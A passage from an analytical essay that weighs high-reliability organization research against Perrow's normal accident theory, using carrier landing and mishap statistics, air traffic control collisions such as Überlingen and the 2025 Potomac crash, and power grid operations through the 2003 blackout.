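The comparison makes the carriers look a little safer than it should. A passenger's risk is per flight, so the fair equivalent for a naval pilot is the risk per landing. Enterprise had averaged about 10,000 landings a year since it entered service. A dozen carriers at that pace would make about 2.4 million landings in twenty years, so six or seven serious errors would be about one in 370,000 landings. Dividing by settings instead, at four per landing, gives about one in 1.5 million, which is close to the group's figure.

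If the fleet had one serious error in 370,000 landings, as the same rough estimate suggests, an average ship would have about an even chance of completing 250,000 landings without one. Enterprise's clean record is therefore good evidence that setting errors are rare throughout the Navy, but it does not show that Enterprise did better than other carriers. The Carl Vinson's record is weaker evidence still, because it rests only on the fact that nobody aboard could remember a reportable incident in the ship's first 70,000 landings.

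The group estimated that an aircraft collides with another object on deck about once in every 7,000 moves. These are mostly small collisions, which the Navy calls crunches, so the figure measures how carefully the crew handles aircraft more than how often disasters happen. Even with only two moves per landing, a deployment of 9,000 landings would produce two or three collisions.

The number of landings in a deployment is uncertain because the group's two main papers give different totals. Rochlin and colleagues put it at 8,000 to 10,000 over six to eight months, but La Porte and Consolini's 1991 article gives a different figure. The earlier figure looks sound, because the carrier Truman recorded its 9,000th landing near the end of a later deployment, in the campaign against Islamic State.

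### Fires, a grounding and the mishap rate

Carriers had suffered several disasters in the twenty years before the Berkeley articles. On 29 July 1967, off Vietnam, an electrical surge on the USS Forrestal fired a rocket from a parked fighter into the fuel tank of another aircraft. Burning fuel spread among armed aircraft, and within two minutes bombs began to explode, killing many of the men fighting the fire. In all, 134 people died.

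In January 1969, exhaust from an engine-starting unit on Enterprise heated a rocket until its warhead exploded, and the fire killed 28 people. In May 1981, an aircraft trying to land on Nimitz at night crashed into others parked on the deck, killing 14 people. Forrestal was at war, but Enterprise was exercising off Hawaii and Nimitz was training off Florida.

These deaths do not affect the Enterprise landing figure, although the 1969 fire happened on the same ship. They matter a great deal for the wider claim that carriers almost never fail. The fleet had three such disasters from 1967 to 1981, an average of one every five years. At that rate, the whole fleet had about a 55 per cent chance of going three years without one, so three years of fieldwork without a disaster do not show that the rate had changed.

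The Forrestal fire is also the best evidence that a flight deck is interactively complex. Crews had been skipping a safety step to save time, the surge came at the wrong moment, and the rocket happened to hit an aircraft full of fuel. Perrow's strict definition of a normal accident might still exclude the fire, because people had broken the rules and the Navy already knew that rockets, fuel and bombs were dangerous together.

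Enterprise, one of the ships the group studied, had a serious accident during the study when it ran onto Bishop Rock, off San Diego, in November 1985. In a note to their article, Rochlin and colleagues suggested that the accident may have been partly due to a difficult exercise that combined two usually separate exercises. The note accompanies a passage about a carrier whose preparation for deployment the Navy had cut by two weeks to save money. That ship had to finish its training in the middle of another exercise, and the researchers saw higher risks to people and equipment.

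The grounding was a failure of navigation, so it doesn't contradict claims about flight operations. The ship was on an exercise off California, so Dulac and colleagues are mistaken to cite the accident as a sign of what combat stress does to a reliable crew. It is better evidence that a rushed schedule can cause trouble outside combat.

The Navy's broadest measure is its rate of Class A mishaps, the most serious category. Task & Purpose's *Navy and Marine aviation accidents doubled amid Red Sea fight* gives the current definition as a mishap that causes a death, a permanent disability, or more than $2.5 million of damage. The Virginian-Pilot reported the older figures, which come from Congress's audit agency, then called the General Accounting Office. The recent figures are from Naval Safety Command's *Mishap Stats* (2026), except those for 2024, which are from its *Mishap Stats FY25* (2025).

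| Fiscal year | Services | Class A flight mishaps per 100,000 flight hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Navy and Marine Corps | 7.3 |
| 1995 | Navy and Marine Corps | 2.2 |
| 2024 | Navy | 1.03 |
| 2025 | Navy | 1.46 |
| 2026, to 25 August | Navy | 1.36 |
| Average of 2016 to 2025 | Navy | 1.00 |

The Berkeley researchers did their fieldwork about midway through the improvement between 1975 and 1995. All the American services improved over those years, from about 4.3 to 1.5, according to The Virginian-Pilot and GAO's *Military Aircraft Safety* (1996). Habits peculiar to carriers cannot explain the progress of the Army and the Air Force, so better aircraft and methods common to all the services may explain much of the Navy's.

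These rates cover all flying, including flights from bases on land, so they don't measure how dangerous a carrier is. The old and new figures are also not strictly comparable. The recent ones leave out the Marine Corps, and the damage threshold was only $1 million in 2000, according to testimony before the U.S. House of Representatives. A higher threshold excludes some accidents.

Naval aviation has never been close to as safe as airline flying, though a reader who hears that carriers operate almost without failure may imagine that it is. Commercial flights in 1995 had fewer than 0.02 accidents per 100,000 hours, so the naval rate was more than 100 times as high. Military flying is harder, so nobody should expect the two rates to match.

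The rise in 2025 may be partly chance. If the true rate equalled the ten-year average, the Navy would still have eleven or more flight mishaps in about one year in seven, given the same flying hours. Chance is a less convincing explanation once the next year is considered. Ceder (2026), in *US Navy reports highest number of Class A aviation, afloat mishaps*, reported that the Navy's combined count of serious accidents involving aircraft and ships had reached its highest level in a decade.

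### Reliability in combat

The Berkeley group watched carriers in peacetime, when flying served only training and readiness, according to Dulac and colleagues. In war, the ship must also meet the demands of a campaign, and safety may no longer come first. Rochlin and colleagues made much the same point in 1987, writing that war shifts the balance between safety and effectiveness, and that a ship must then take certain risks to be where it is needed.

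Dulac and colleagues found no statistics comparing carrier accidents in peace and war. The best recent evidence is the deployment of the Truman and its escorts from September 2024 to May 2025, much of it spent fighting the Houthi movement in Yemen. The group lost three fighter jets and the carrier collided with a merchant ship, but nobody died. In December 2025, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* summarized the Navy's four inquiries, and the Associated Press reported further details from the full reports.

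The first loss came on 22 December 2024. After hours of defending against missiles and drones, the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook returning Truman fighters for incoming missiles and fired at two of them. The first shot destroyed a fighter after its crew had ejected, and the cruiser stopped the second missile shortly before it would have hit the other. Investigators blamed a lack of joint training between the cruiser and the rest of the group, and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague is about to make a mistake. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) quotes their judgment that the captain's decision to fire was neither "reasonable" nor "prudent".

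This accident arose in combat, but some of its causes were older. Seck (2025), in *Five minutes of chaos*, traces it to a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. The Berkeley researchers gave a similar warning in 1987 about cutting time at sea.

On 12 February 2025 Truman hit the merchant ship Besiktas-M near Port Said, at the northern end of the Suez Canal. The carrier was behind schedule and moving so fast that it would have needed almost a mile and a half to stop. Sailors described a culture of "just get it done". Investigators called the collision avoidable, and the Navy removed the captain. No missile was in the air at the time, but the pressure to return to the Red Sea was a factor.

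The second fighter went overboard on 28 April. The crew was moving it in the hangar, and the doors, which should have been shut, were open because the aircraft was in the way. A missile was approaching, so the bridge ordered sharp turns without warning the hangar. The deck was more slippery than usual because constant flying had prevented the crew from scrubbing it every ten days. As the ship tilted, the brakes failed to hold, and the fighter and its towing tractor slid into the sea.

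A week later, on 6 May, an arresting wire failed as another fighter landed, and the aircraft went over the side. Somebody had left out a small part that should have held a connecting pin in place, and the pin worked its way out over at least 50 landings until it broke. Investigators blamed poor maintenance, too few people, and a lack of knowledge and training. Maintenance staff said the pace of operations was one of their greatest difficulties. The strike group's commander, Rear Admiral Sean Bailey, called the accident "entirely preventable".

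The Enterprise figure is narrow because it counts only landings without a setting error, and this last loss would not have broken such a record. The arresting gear failed and the Navy lost an aircraft, but as far as the investigators found, nobody had set the brake for the wrong weight.

Combat reduced Truman's slack in several ways that Leveson and colleagues would expect. The ship could not choose to stay out of range until the hangar doors were closed, and its crew had less time for cleaning and repairs. But combat does not always reduce slack. On Truman's earlier deployment against Islamic State, the ship faced no comparable missile threat, and its aircraft still made more than 9,000 landings. Attacks on the ship probably reduce slack more than bombing missions do.

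The fleet-wide numbers give this some support. Task & Purpose judged that four of the Navy's serious aviation mishaps in fiscal 2025 were connected with the Red Sea fighting. If the Navy's revised total of 12 still includes all four, the other eight are fewer than the ten-year average of 10.7. But the Navy also had 15 such mishaps in 2022, a year without a comparable naval campaign. GAO had earlier found no direct link between the pace of operations and accidents, and it repeated that finding in 1998, though its data came largely from years when American carriers were not under fire.

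Carriers also keep losing aircraft outside combat. In July 2022 the Truman lost a fighter in heavy weather (LaGrone, 2023, *F/A-18E Super Hornet Loss in Mediterranean Sea Investigation*). In October 2025 a helicopter and a fighter from the Nimitz crashed separately in the South China Sea. On 28 September 2026 an EA-18G electronic-warfare aircraft had an accident while landing on the USS Dwight D. Eisenhower off Virginia (Seapower Magazine, 2026, *Two Navy Flyers Safely Recovered Following EA-18G Mishap*). Both aviators ejected and survived, and Ceder reported eight people injured. *Navy Identifies EA-18G Growler As Type Involved In Mishap* (Altman and Ellis-Jones, 2026) discussed the failure of an arresting wire, but the cause was unconfirmed at the time.

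The peacetime objection is valid but incomplete, because even peacetime flying failed too often to support the counterexample. A narrower claim is still defensible, that crews very rarely set the arresting gear wrongly with serious results. This is an achievement in a procedure they repeat hundreds of times a day, though the procedure is also one of the most linear parts of the operation.

The Truman accidents do not prove Perrow right either. Three of the four fit his category of component failure accidents, since investigators found poor training, bad seamanship and neglected maintenance that the Navy could have corrected. The loss of the aircraft from the hangar comes closest to a normal accident. An open door, a dirty deck, a missing warning and faulty brakes might each have done little harm without the ship's turn, and the Navy found that everyone had acted within standard procedures.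 Investigators still recommended that the sailor operating the brakes lose his qualifications, although the aircraft had sunk and nobody could establish why the brakes had failed.

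## How air traffic control keeps aircraft apart and how often it fails

Air traffic controllers, like flight deck crews, handle aircraft that cannot stop in the air, but they have far more space and can keep most traffic on the ground until there is room for it. If that slack explains their good safety record, the record is poor evidence against Perrow, because he expects normal accidents only in tightly coupled systems.

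### Sectors, spacing and flow control

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs the American system. Tower controllers direct aircraft on the runways and close to the airport, approach controllers guide the climb and descent, and controllers in about twenty en route centers handle the flight in between. Each center divides its airspace into sectors, blocks with fixed boundaries and their own radio frequencies. One controller, often with an assistant, is responsible for the traffic in a sector.

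In most en route airspace, controllers must keep aircraft at least five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Either is enough, so one airliner may pass directly above another. Near airports, the horizontal minimum is usually three miles. In the 1980s, the vertical minimum was 2,000 feet at the heights where jets cruise.

As an aircraft nears the edge of a sector, its controller offers it to the controller of the next sector, a procedure called a handoff. The first controller tells the pilot to change frequency only after the second has accepted the aircraft on the screen. A controller who already has too many aircraft can refuse, and the first must then slow the aircraft, turn it or make it circle.

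Traffic managers try to hold traffic back before a sector has more aircraft than its controller can manage. The number of aircraft in a sector equals their arrival rate multiplied by the time each one stays. If a controller can manage 15 aircraft at once and each takes 15 minutes to cross, the sector can accept 60 an hour. If 80 are due in an hour, the managers have to delay or reroute 20. They can ask for wider gaps between aircraft, assign each one a time to cross a certain point (called metering), or keep flights at their departure airports.

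After President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 striking controllers in August 1981, the FAA relied more on holding flights on the ground. By the time the Berkeley group studied air traffic control a few years later, the system's managers had learned to limit traffic to what a reduced staff could handle.

Two automatic warnings back up the controller. Computers on the ground sound a conflict alert when radar tracks come too close together. The traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) on board an aircraft works independently of the controller's radar, by exchanging signals with the transponders of nearby aircraft. It first gives a traffic advisory, so that the pilots look for the other aircraft. If the two aircraft keep getting closer, it gives a resolution advisory, which tells the pilots to climb or descend. When both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units coordinate their advisories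 so that the aircraft move in opposite directions. American airlines fitted TCAS widely only in the early 1990s, so it explains almost none of the record that the Berkeley group reported.

### One aircraft in a busy sector

Suppose an airliner flying at 35,000 feet and 480 knots, or eight miles a minute, enters a sector 120 miles across. It will take 15 minutes to cross. The controller accepted the handoff a little earlier and has already noticed a second aircraft at the same height and speed, on a course that crosses the first aircraft's at a right angle. Each is 40 miles from the crossing point, so they will meet there in five minutes.

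The controller can turn one aircraft, slow it or change its height. Here, the controller tells the airliner to descend to 34,000 feet. The pilot repeats the instruction while the controller listens for mistakes. The descent takes about a minute. That leaves three or four minutes to notice if the pilot misheard or the aircraft has not descended, and to try something else. Meanwhile, the controller is doing the same for perhaps a dozen other aircraft.

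Once the two aircraft have passed the crossing point, the controller may have to slow the airliner because too many flights are heading for the same airport. The next sector's controller then accepts the airliner, and its pilot changes frequency.

Two aircraft on these courses approach each other at about 11 miles a minute. If nobody acts, they will collide 27 seconds after they are five miles apart, or 19 seconds if they are flying head-on. Losing the required spacing therefore turns a loosely coupled system into a very tightly coupled one.

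### Does a loosened system refute Perrow?

Leveson and colleagues argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately made it loosely coupled. They point to its division into sectors and phases of flight, with limited and controlled links between them. They also cite the use of separate airspace for different kinds of flying and spacing between aircraft that is wide enough for controllers to correct a mistake in time.

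Perrow partly agrees. In *Accidents, Normal* he credits spacing rules and fixed routes with some of this slack, but still counts air traffic control among the systems his theory covers. Both can be true only if the system is still fairly tightly coupled despite the slack. His chart has separate entries for aircraft and airways, but it does not settle the question because he gave air traffic control as an example of a system he might have placed by its safety record.

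Researchers can avoid that circularity here by measuring the slack in miles and minutes, without looking at accidents. By that measure, an ordinary en route sector is loosely coupled. Its good record therefore agrees with Perrow's theory, and with his advice to redesign dangerous systems so that trouble spreads more slowly. But the record weakens the case for abandoning such systems, since managers loosened this one and still moved an enormous amount of traffic.

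Complexity is harder to judge. A thunderstorm over one large airport can fill sectors hundreds of miles away with diverted aircraft, and different sectors share radar, telephone lines and computer networks. Leveson and colleagues therefore go too far when they describe the sectors as non-interacting.

### What the Berkeley figure counts

La Porte and Consolini reported that US controllers had handled more than 75 million aircraft a year for five years without a midair collision between two aircraft under positive radar control. Positive control means that controllers, not pilots, are responsible for keeping the aircraft apart. The total counts a flight once for each facility that handles it, so there were far fewer than 75 million flights a year. By the 3/n rule, five years without such a collision is too short a period to show that they are very rare.

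The claim also excludes collisions on the ground and any collision in which one aircraft was not under positive control. Two accidents from the period show how much these exclusions matter.

On 31 August 1986, an Aeroméxico DC-9 descending towards Los Angeles struck a small private Piper over the suburb of Cerritos. All 67 people in the two aircraft died, along with 15 on the ground. The Piper's pilot had entered restricted airspace without permission, and its transponder did not report its height. The controller directing the DC-9 did not know about the Piper and did not warn the airliner's crew. Investigators concluded that the probable cause was the air traffic control system's limited ability to prevent collisions. The Berkeley figure excludes the accident because controllers were directing only one of the aircraft.

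On 1 February 1991, in the year La Porte and Consolini's article appeared, a controller at Los Angeles sent a SkyWest commuter aircraft onto a runway to wait for take-off, then lost track of it while dealing with other traffic and cleared a USAir Boeing 737 to land on the same runway. The collision killed 35 people. Both crews were following the controller's instructions, so this was a much clearer failure of air traffic control than Cerritos. It would still not have counted against the record, because it happened on the ground.

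The Berkeley claim is accurate as worded, and it describes the task that controllers can manage most fully. It doesn't describe the risk to passengers, who are as likely to die in a collision with a stray private aircraft as in one between two airliners under air traffic control.

### Überlingen

The collision over Überlingen in southern Germany on the night of 1 July 2002 meets every condition in the Berkeley wording, except that it happened outside the United States. A Russian Tupolev airliner carrying 69 people, many of them schoolchildren, hit a DHL cargo Boeing with two pilots aboard. One controller, working in Zurich for the Swiss air traffic control company Skyguide, had both aircraft under radar control.

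Two controllers were on duty, but one was resting, a night-time practice that managers tolerated. The other was working at two screens. Technicians were servicing the radar computers, which removed the visual conflict warning. They had also shut down the main telephone system, and the backup line was faulty. The working controller spent several minutes trying to phone an airport about a late arrival. Meanwhile, controllers in Karlsruhe could see the danger on their screens but could not get through to Zurich by phone.

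About 43 seconds before the collision, the controller noticed the conflict and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS, but the Tupolev's crew continued to follow the controller, who repeated the instruction to descend without knowing what TCAS had advised. Both aircraft descended until they collided, killing all 71 people aboard.

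The case for calling this a normal accident is strong. Several failures, most of them minor, combined to leave one person without help or warning. Two safeguards then worked against each other, though either alone would probably have prevented the collision. Perrow has this kind of interaction in mind when he objects that safety devices add complexity.

One objection is that managers should not have left one person to run two screens. The other is that the most important link was foreseeable, at least to anyone who had studied the near-collision of two Japan Airlines jets in January 2001, when one crew followed a controller's instruction instead of a conflicting TCAS advisory.

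On balance, Überlingen fits the definition of a normal accident, though it is not a pure case, because people made serious mistakes. Three Mile Island also had a precursor, at Davis-Besse, so it would be inconsistent to accept one accident as normal and reject the other because it had a precursor. Nobody in Zurich had anticipated how the maintenance, the dead telephones, the late arrival and the two contradictory instructions would interact. The accident happened on a quiet night in a system that is loosely coupled most of the time, which suggests that an average rating for a whole industry can hide the conditions in which accidents occur.

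### The collision near Washington

On 29 January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet and a US Army helicopter collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. It was the deadliest American aviation accident since November 2001, according to *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates the country's air accidents. NTSB chairwoman Homendy gave Congress the full analysis from the board's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (2026).

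One controller in the tower was directing both airplanes and helicopters, normally separate jobs at busy times. Aircraft were arriving too close together to leave room for departures, so about five minutes before the collision the controller asked the jet's crew to switch from the main runway to runway 33. Their new path crossed a helicopter route along the river.

About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew about the jet and said it was circling to runway 33. Radio interference blocked the word "circling", which might have alerted them that the jet would turn across their path. The instructor pilot almost immediately said they had the jet in sight and asked for visual separation, under which pilots keep clear by eye and no minimum distance applies. The controller agreed. The NTSB thinks the instructor had probably picked out the wrong aircraft from a cluster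 of distant lights.

About 90 seconds before the collision, the controller had 12 aircraft to watch. A conflict alert sounded about 20 seconds before impact. Controllers at this tower heard such alerts often, and researchers estimate that more than 80 per cent of them are nuisance alerts. The controller asked the helicopter crew whether they could see the jet and told them to pass behind it, but someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone button for 0.8 seconds and blocked the key words.

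In the jet, TCAS gave a traffic advisory at about the same time. It could not tell the pilots to climb because its designers had suppressed resolution advisories for descending aircraft below 900 feet to avoid false alarms. The two aircraft collided at about 278 feet. The NTSB calculated that a newer type of warning system could have alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision.

The layout of the airspace suggests that this was not a normal accident, even though a word was lost, an instruction was blocked and a safeguard stayed silent. Helicopters on that route were supposed to stay below 200 feet, which left as little as 75 feet between them and a jet approaching runway 33. The helicopter's altimeter probably read about 100 feet too low, which was within its permitted tolerances. An ordinary instrument error could eliminate the entire gap. Without visual separation, the controller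 would have had to keep the two aircraft 1.5 miles apart horizontally or 500 feet apart vertically.

After a helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided at almost the same place in 2013, a group of tower controllers proposed moving or closing that part of the route. Nothing came of it, and their managers never explained why. The group also asked the FAA to mark danger spots on the helicopter chart, but the agency refused because it used the term "hotspots" only for ground movements.

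The FAA also had plenty of data:

| Measure | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Helicopters on the two river routes within 500 feet of an airplane | January 2018 to February 2025 | 348 encounters |
| Pilots' reports of close calls with helicopters near the airport | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 reports |
| Helicopter flights on the northern part of the accident route that exceeded its height limit | January 2024 to January 2025 | 260 of 523 flights |
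| Possible safety events that software flagged around the airport | June 2022 to May 2025 | 874 reports |

FAA reviewers classified none of the 874 flagged events as a near midair collision. According to Homendy, they looked mainly at whether anyone had broken a rule, not at how close the aircraft came. Nobody at the agency had used the radar data to count close encounters or height violations before the accident. The Army had no program to monitor its helicopters' flight data, and its pilots had filed no reports of near collisions in the area.

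The FAA had let flow control weaken as well. Approach controllers had agreed to leave four miles between arrivals, but an FAA review found that they left less about 40 per cent of the time. A metering system had been available to them for at least ten years, and they had trained on it but never switched it on. In 2023 they asked for a lower arrival rate, but their manager said the request went no further because it was "too political". Tower controllers said they habitually coped with the traffic by sending arrivals to runway 33 and relying on helicopter pilots to avoid them.

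This was a component failure accident. AIN's *NTSB Probable Cause Cites FAA Lapses in DCA Midair Collision* (2026) quotes the NTSB's probable cause, starting with the FAA's decision to put a helicopter route so close to a runway approach. The tower's controllers had foreseen the link between the route and the approach and proposed a remedy. One altimeter error and one mistaken sighting were nearly enough to cause the collision over the Potomac, whereas the collision at Überlingen required safeguards to conflict.

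The accident is nevertheless good evidence for Leveson and colleagues' explanation of why air traffic control is usually safe. In one part of the system, the FAA had given up spacing, height and a second person watching to move more aircraft, and that part became tightly coupled.

Whether the collision breaks the Berkeley record depends on the meaning of "positive radar control". Both aircraft were on radar, and the same controller was talking to both. A strict reading could exclude the accident because the controller had left the spacing to the helicopter's pilots. That would be hard to defend, since visual separation was the tower's main method of keeping helicopters and airplanes apart in clear weather. If the accident is excluded, three American accidents, at Cerritos, Los Angeles and Washington, which killed 184 people in total, all fall outside the record.

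The wider record is still very good. American airlines and other operators make about 16 million flights a year. No accident as deadly happened in the more than 23 years between the one in November 2001 and this one. But the near misses at Washington show that part of the system was much less safe than its collision record suggested.

### Staff shortages and outages

The Washington tower had fewer controllers than its target, but the NTSB found that enough people were on duty that night to staff the two jobs separately. The supervisor chose not to split them. He had been working for more than four hours, over two of them as supervisor, and the rules on controllers' breaks did not cover supervisors. So the accident resulted more from how the tower used its staff than from understaffing.

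Staff shortages usually cause delays, because managers reduce traffic to what the available controllers can handle. During the federal government shutdown in November 2025, controllers were working without pay and absences rose. The FAA ordered airlines to cut flights at 40 busy airports, starting with a 4 per cent reduction. Such cuts are expensive and unpopular, but they restore spare capacity before controllers lose track of any aircraft.

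Managers have less time to respond to equipment failures. On 28 April 2025, the controllers in Philadelphia who guide traffic into Newark, New Jersey, lost radar and radio contact for up to 90 seconds. No aircraft collided. Several controllers then took leave to recover from the stress, and the FAA slowed arrivals at Newark, causing long delays and many cancellations. A second outage of about 90 seconds followed on 9 May.

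The spacing between aircraft gave the Newark controllers only a little time. An aircraft approaching at 180 knots covers 4.5 miles in 90 seconds, which is more than the three-mile minimum separation. Aircraft following one another at the same speed would keep their distance without a controller, but those on converging paths would have to rely on their last instructions, their pilots' eyesight and TCAS.

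The most serious outage came on 13 November 2026. A contractor was replacing an old copper connection with fiber at a remote FAA site in El Dorado, Arkansas, when a router there began flooding the national network with data. ABC News' *Nationwide ground stop lifted after more than 4 hours* (2026) reported that the fault affected every en route center. Controllers had intermittent gaps in radar and communications, and the FAA stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours. It was the longest nationwide ground stop in 25 years, according to Newsday's *Thousands of flights canceled as airlines work to dig out* (2026).

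The FAA counted about 12,462 cancellations but cautioned that the ground stop had not directly caused all of them. Silverman (2026) reported in *FAA must rethink when upgrades are made after nationwide ground stop* that a similar problem appeared in Amarillo, Texas, where workers had finished the same kind of job weeks earlier. The FAA then disabled the broadcasting function on 69 routers as a precaution. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said that crews had done such work thousands of times without trouble, and that they had been allowed to do it during the day at remote sites because the risk seemed low. Two days after the failure, investigators still did not know its root cause.

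The fault is strong evidence that the system is interactively complex. Sectors thousands of miles apart lost service together because they shared a network, and a risk assessment had missed the danger. Sector boundaries and handoffs between controllers could not contain such a failure.

It ended in delay because most of the aircraft could wait safely at the gate for hours, unlike a reactor losing its cooling water. More than 3,000 flights were already in the air and could not stop. All of them landed safely, helped by the distance between them and by equipment that failed only intermittently. A complete loss of radar and radio at the busiest hour would be a harder test, since a ground stop can only keep more aircraft from taking off.

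## How power grids are kept in balance and how often they collapse

A power grid stores very little electricity, so power stations have to produce what customers use at every moment, and a large mismatch can black out a region within seconds. Air traffic managers, by contrast, can hold flights at the gate until there is room for them. This makes the grid the most tightly coupled of the Berkeley group's three cases and potentially the best counterexample to Perrow, though the group published the least about it.

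### Frequency, voltage and reserves

The current alternates 60 times a second (60 hertz) in American grids and 50 times a second in European ones. All the conventional generators on one grid turn in step. If customers use more power than the turbines supply, the difference comes from the energy of the spinning machines, so they slow down and the frequency falls. If customers use less, the frequency rises. Operators can therefore tell from the frequency whether the whole grid has too little power or too much.

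After a power station fails, the frequency at first falls at a rate of about

f × ΔP / (2 × H × S) hertz per second,

where f is the normal frequency, ΔP the lost power and S the capacity of the machines still running. H is the number of seconds for which their stored energy could supply their full output. Suppose a grid with 50,000 megawatts of machines and an H of four seconds loses a 1,000-megawatt station. The frequency starts to fall by 0.15 hertz per second. If nothing responded, it would pass 59.5 hertz, where some American grids begin to cut off customers automatically, in little more than three seconds.

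No person can react that fast, so the first response is automatic. Within seconds, governors at other stations respond to the drop in speed by letting more steam or water into the turbines. This stops the fall but leaves the frequency slightly low. Over the next few minutes, a control-center computer signals selected stations to produce more until the frequency is back to normal. Dispatchers then bring on slower generators so the fast reserves are free for the next failure. They can also ask customers to use less. Planetizen reported that during a heat wave in September 2022, an alert to Californians' phones cut demand by 2,600 megawatts in 45 minutes.

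Frequency is nearly the same across a grid, but voltage varies from place to place. Voltage depends largely on reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. The power engineer Bialek (2026), in *Iberian blackout*, explains that producing reactive power raises the local voltage and absorbing it lowers the voltage. A transmission line absorbs reactive power when heavily loaded and produces it when lightly loaded, so voltages tend to rise when lines carry little power. Operators correct the voltage with generators and with shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power.

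### Surviving the loss of any one element

Operators must run the grid so that it can lose any single line, transformer or generator without overloading the rest. Engineers call this the N-1 rule.

Suppose three identical lines, each able to carry 500 megawatts, connect a city to its power stations. If the city uses 900 megawatts, each line carries 300. When one fails, the other two carry 450 each and the city keeps its power. If the city uses 1,200 megawatts, each line carries 400. When one fails, the other two have to carry 600 each, so they overload and disconnect, and the whole city loses power. The rule therefore limits the flow to 1,000 megawatts, the most that two lines can carry, although all three together could carry 1,500.

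After one line has failed, the safe limit drops to 500 megawatts, because the grid must now be able to survive losing a second line. American operators normally have about 30 minutes to reach the new limit. The rule gives the grid some spare capacity, but it does not cover two unrelated failures in quick succession or a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several safeguards at once.

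### What the Berkeley group published on the utility

In their 1991 article, La Porte and Consolini name Pacific Gas and Electric as one of their three cases but take their examples from the carriers and air traffic control. Schulman's main article on the company, from 1993, is about the nuclear plant at Diablo Canyon. The group gave no count of grid failures comparable to the Enterprise landings or the five years without a midair collision, so the 3/n rule cannot be applied to the grid.

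The closest study from Berkeley, von Meier's *Occupational Cultures as a Challenge to Technological Innovation* (2002), examines how engineers and operators at utilities think and why they disagreed about automating the local networks that deliver power to customers. She interviewed 71 people at six utilities, three of them in California. She does not name the companies in describing her sample, but Pacific Gas and Electric was probably among them, because all the American ones were investor-owned and California has only three large investor-owned utilities.

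Von Meier found that engineers treat the grid as a set of parts and model mainly the intended connections between them. They tend to want more speed, information and control. Operators, who work with the equipment in real time, are more doubtful about automation. A model limited to intended connections will miss the hidden interactions that Perrow's theory describes. But von Meier set out to develop hypotheses, not to test them, and she did not measure reliability.

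*A control room metric for evaluating success and failure in high reliability* (2017) reports that after the 1989 San Francisco earthquake, the company's unit responsible for local power restored service quickly, and its director mainly credited supervisors who had kept out of the way. The anecdote is limited evidence because it concerns recovery from a blackout and comes from the person in charge.

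### California's grid operator in the crisis of 2000–01

Researchers studied a grid control room closely only after California had reorganized its electricity industry. In 1998 the new California Independent System Operator began running the high-voltage lines owned by Pacific Gas and Electric and the state's other large utilities. Two years later a badly designed market, a dry year, expensive natural gas and too few power stations produced a crisis. Electricity prices soared, and Pacific Gas and Electric filed for bankruptcy in April 2001.

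Schulman, Roe and colleagues chose this case for *High Reliability and the Management of Critical Infrastructures* (2004) because both theories predicted trouble. In Perrow's view, joining the state's grids and sending new flows of power through them made the system more complex and more tightly coupled. The earlier Berkeley view was that reliable organizations needed stable conditions and firm control over their own operations, and the new operator had neither. Roe and Schulman later extended the case study to 2006 in *High Reliability Management*.

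The researchers watched the control room at work and distinguished four ways of operating, which depend on how stable the grid is and how many options the operators have left:

| Conditions | What operators do | The researchers' name |
|---|---|---|
| Stable, many options | Line up alternatives in advance | Just in case |
| Unstable, many options | Improvise as events unfold | Just in time |
| Unstable, few options | Apply quick fixes at high risk | Just for now |
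| Emergency, options nearly gone | Impose one plan on everyone | Just this way |

Dispatchers cannot control the weather or demand, so they keep the grid steady by constantly changing what they do, whereas a nuclear plant produces steady results by keeping its conditions steady. Dispatchers consider it a crisis when they run out of options, which may happen well before any customer loses power.

The power mostly stayed on. Operators ordered rolling blackouts, in which they cut off one group of customers after another, on six days in 2001, for no more than 30 hours in all. If demand averaged 30,000 megawatts over the year, the slightly more than 14,000 megawatt-hours they cut was about 0.005 per cent of the year's demand, or an average of less than an hour without power per household.

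Schulman and colleagues concluded that these operators had kept the grid reliable under real-time pressure, and that complexity and tight coupling can even help, because a connected grid offers more ways to solve a problem. The conclusion is plausible, though they had no figures from before the crisis for comparison. California's crisis was also an easier test of a tightly coupled system than a sudden fault, because the main problem was a shortage of power, which operators could often foresee hours ahead and relieve by cutting off some customers.

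They also use "complexity" differently from Perrow, who meant hidden interactions. He lists having several ways to reach a goal as a trait of loosely coupled systems, so the operators succeeded partly because they still had slack.

### The blackout of August 2003

A sudden fault tested the grid of the north-eastern United States and Ontario on 14 August 2003. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force reconstructed the sequence of events in its final report (2004).

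At 1:31 p.m. a generator near Cleveland, Ohio, shut down, which removed some of the area's voltage support. At 2:14 a hidden programming flaw stalled the alarm software in the control room of FirstEnergy, the local utility. Nothing on the screens showed this, so the operators took the lack of alarms to mean that all was well. The regional coordinator was supposed to provide a second check. But to correct an error, an analyst there had switched off the automatic trigger of a program that estimates the state of the grid, and had forgotten to switch it back on.

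At 3:05 a major line touched a tree and disconnected, although it was carrying only 44 per cent of its rated load. Its power moved to other lines, which grew hotter and sagged. A second line touched a tree at 3:32, at 88 per cent of its rating, and a third at 3:41, at 93 per cent. Smaller lines around Akron then began to fail. FirstEnergy's operators received worried phone calls from outside but did not understand how weak the grid had become.

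Just before 4:06 another large line disconnected without touching anything. Its protective relay had responded to high current and low voltage as if there were a short circuit. Power surged onto other lines, and relays across the region disconnected lines and generators one after another. By 4:13 about 50 million people had lost power. The task force estimated that the operators could have prevented the blackout by cutting off about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before that line disconnected. The blackout eventually cut off 61,800 megawatts.

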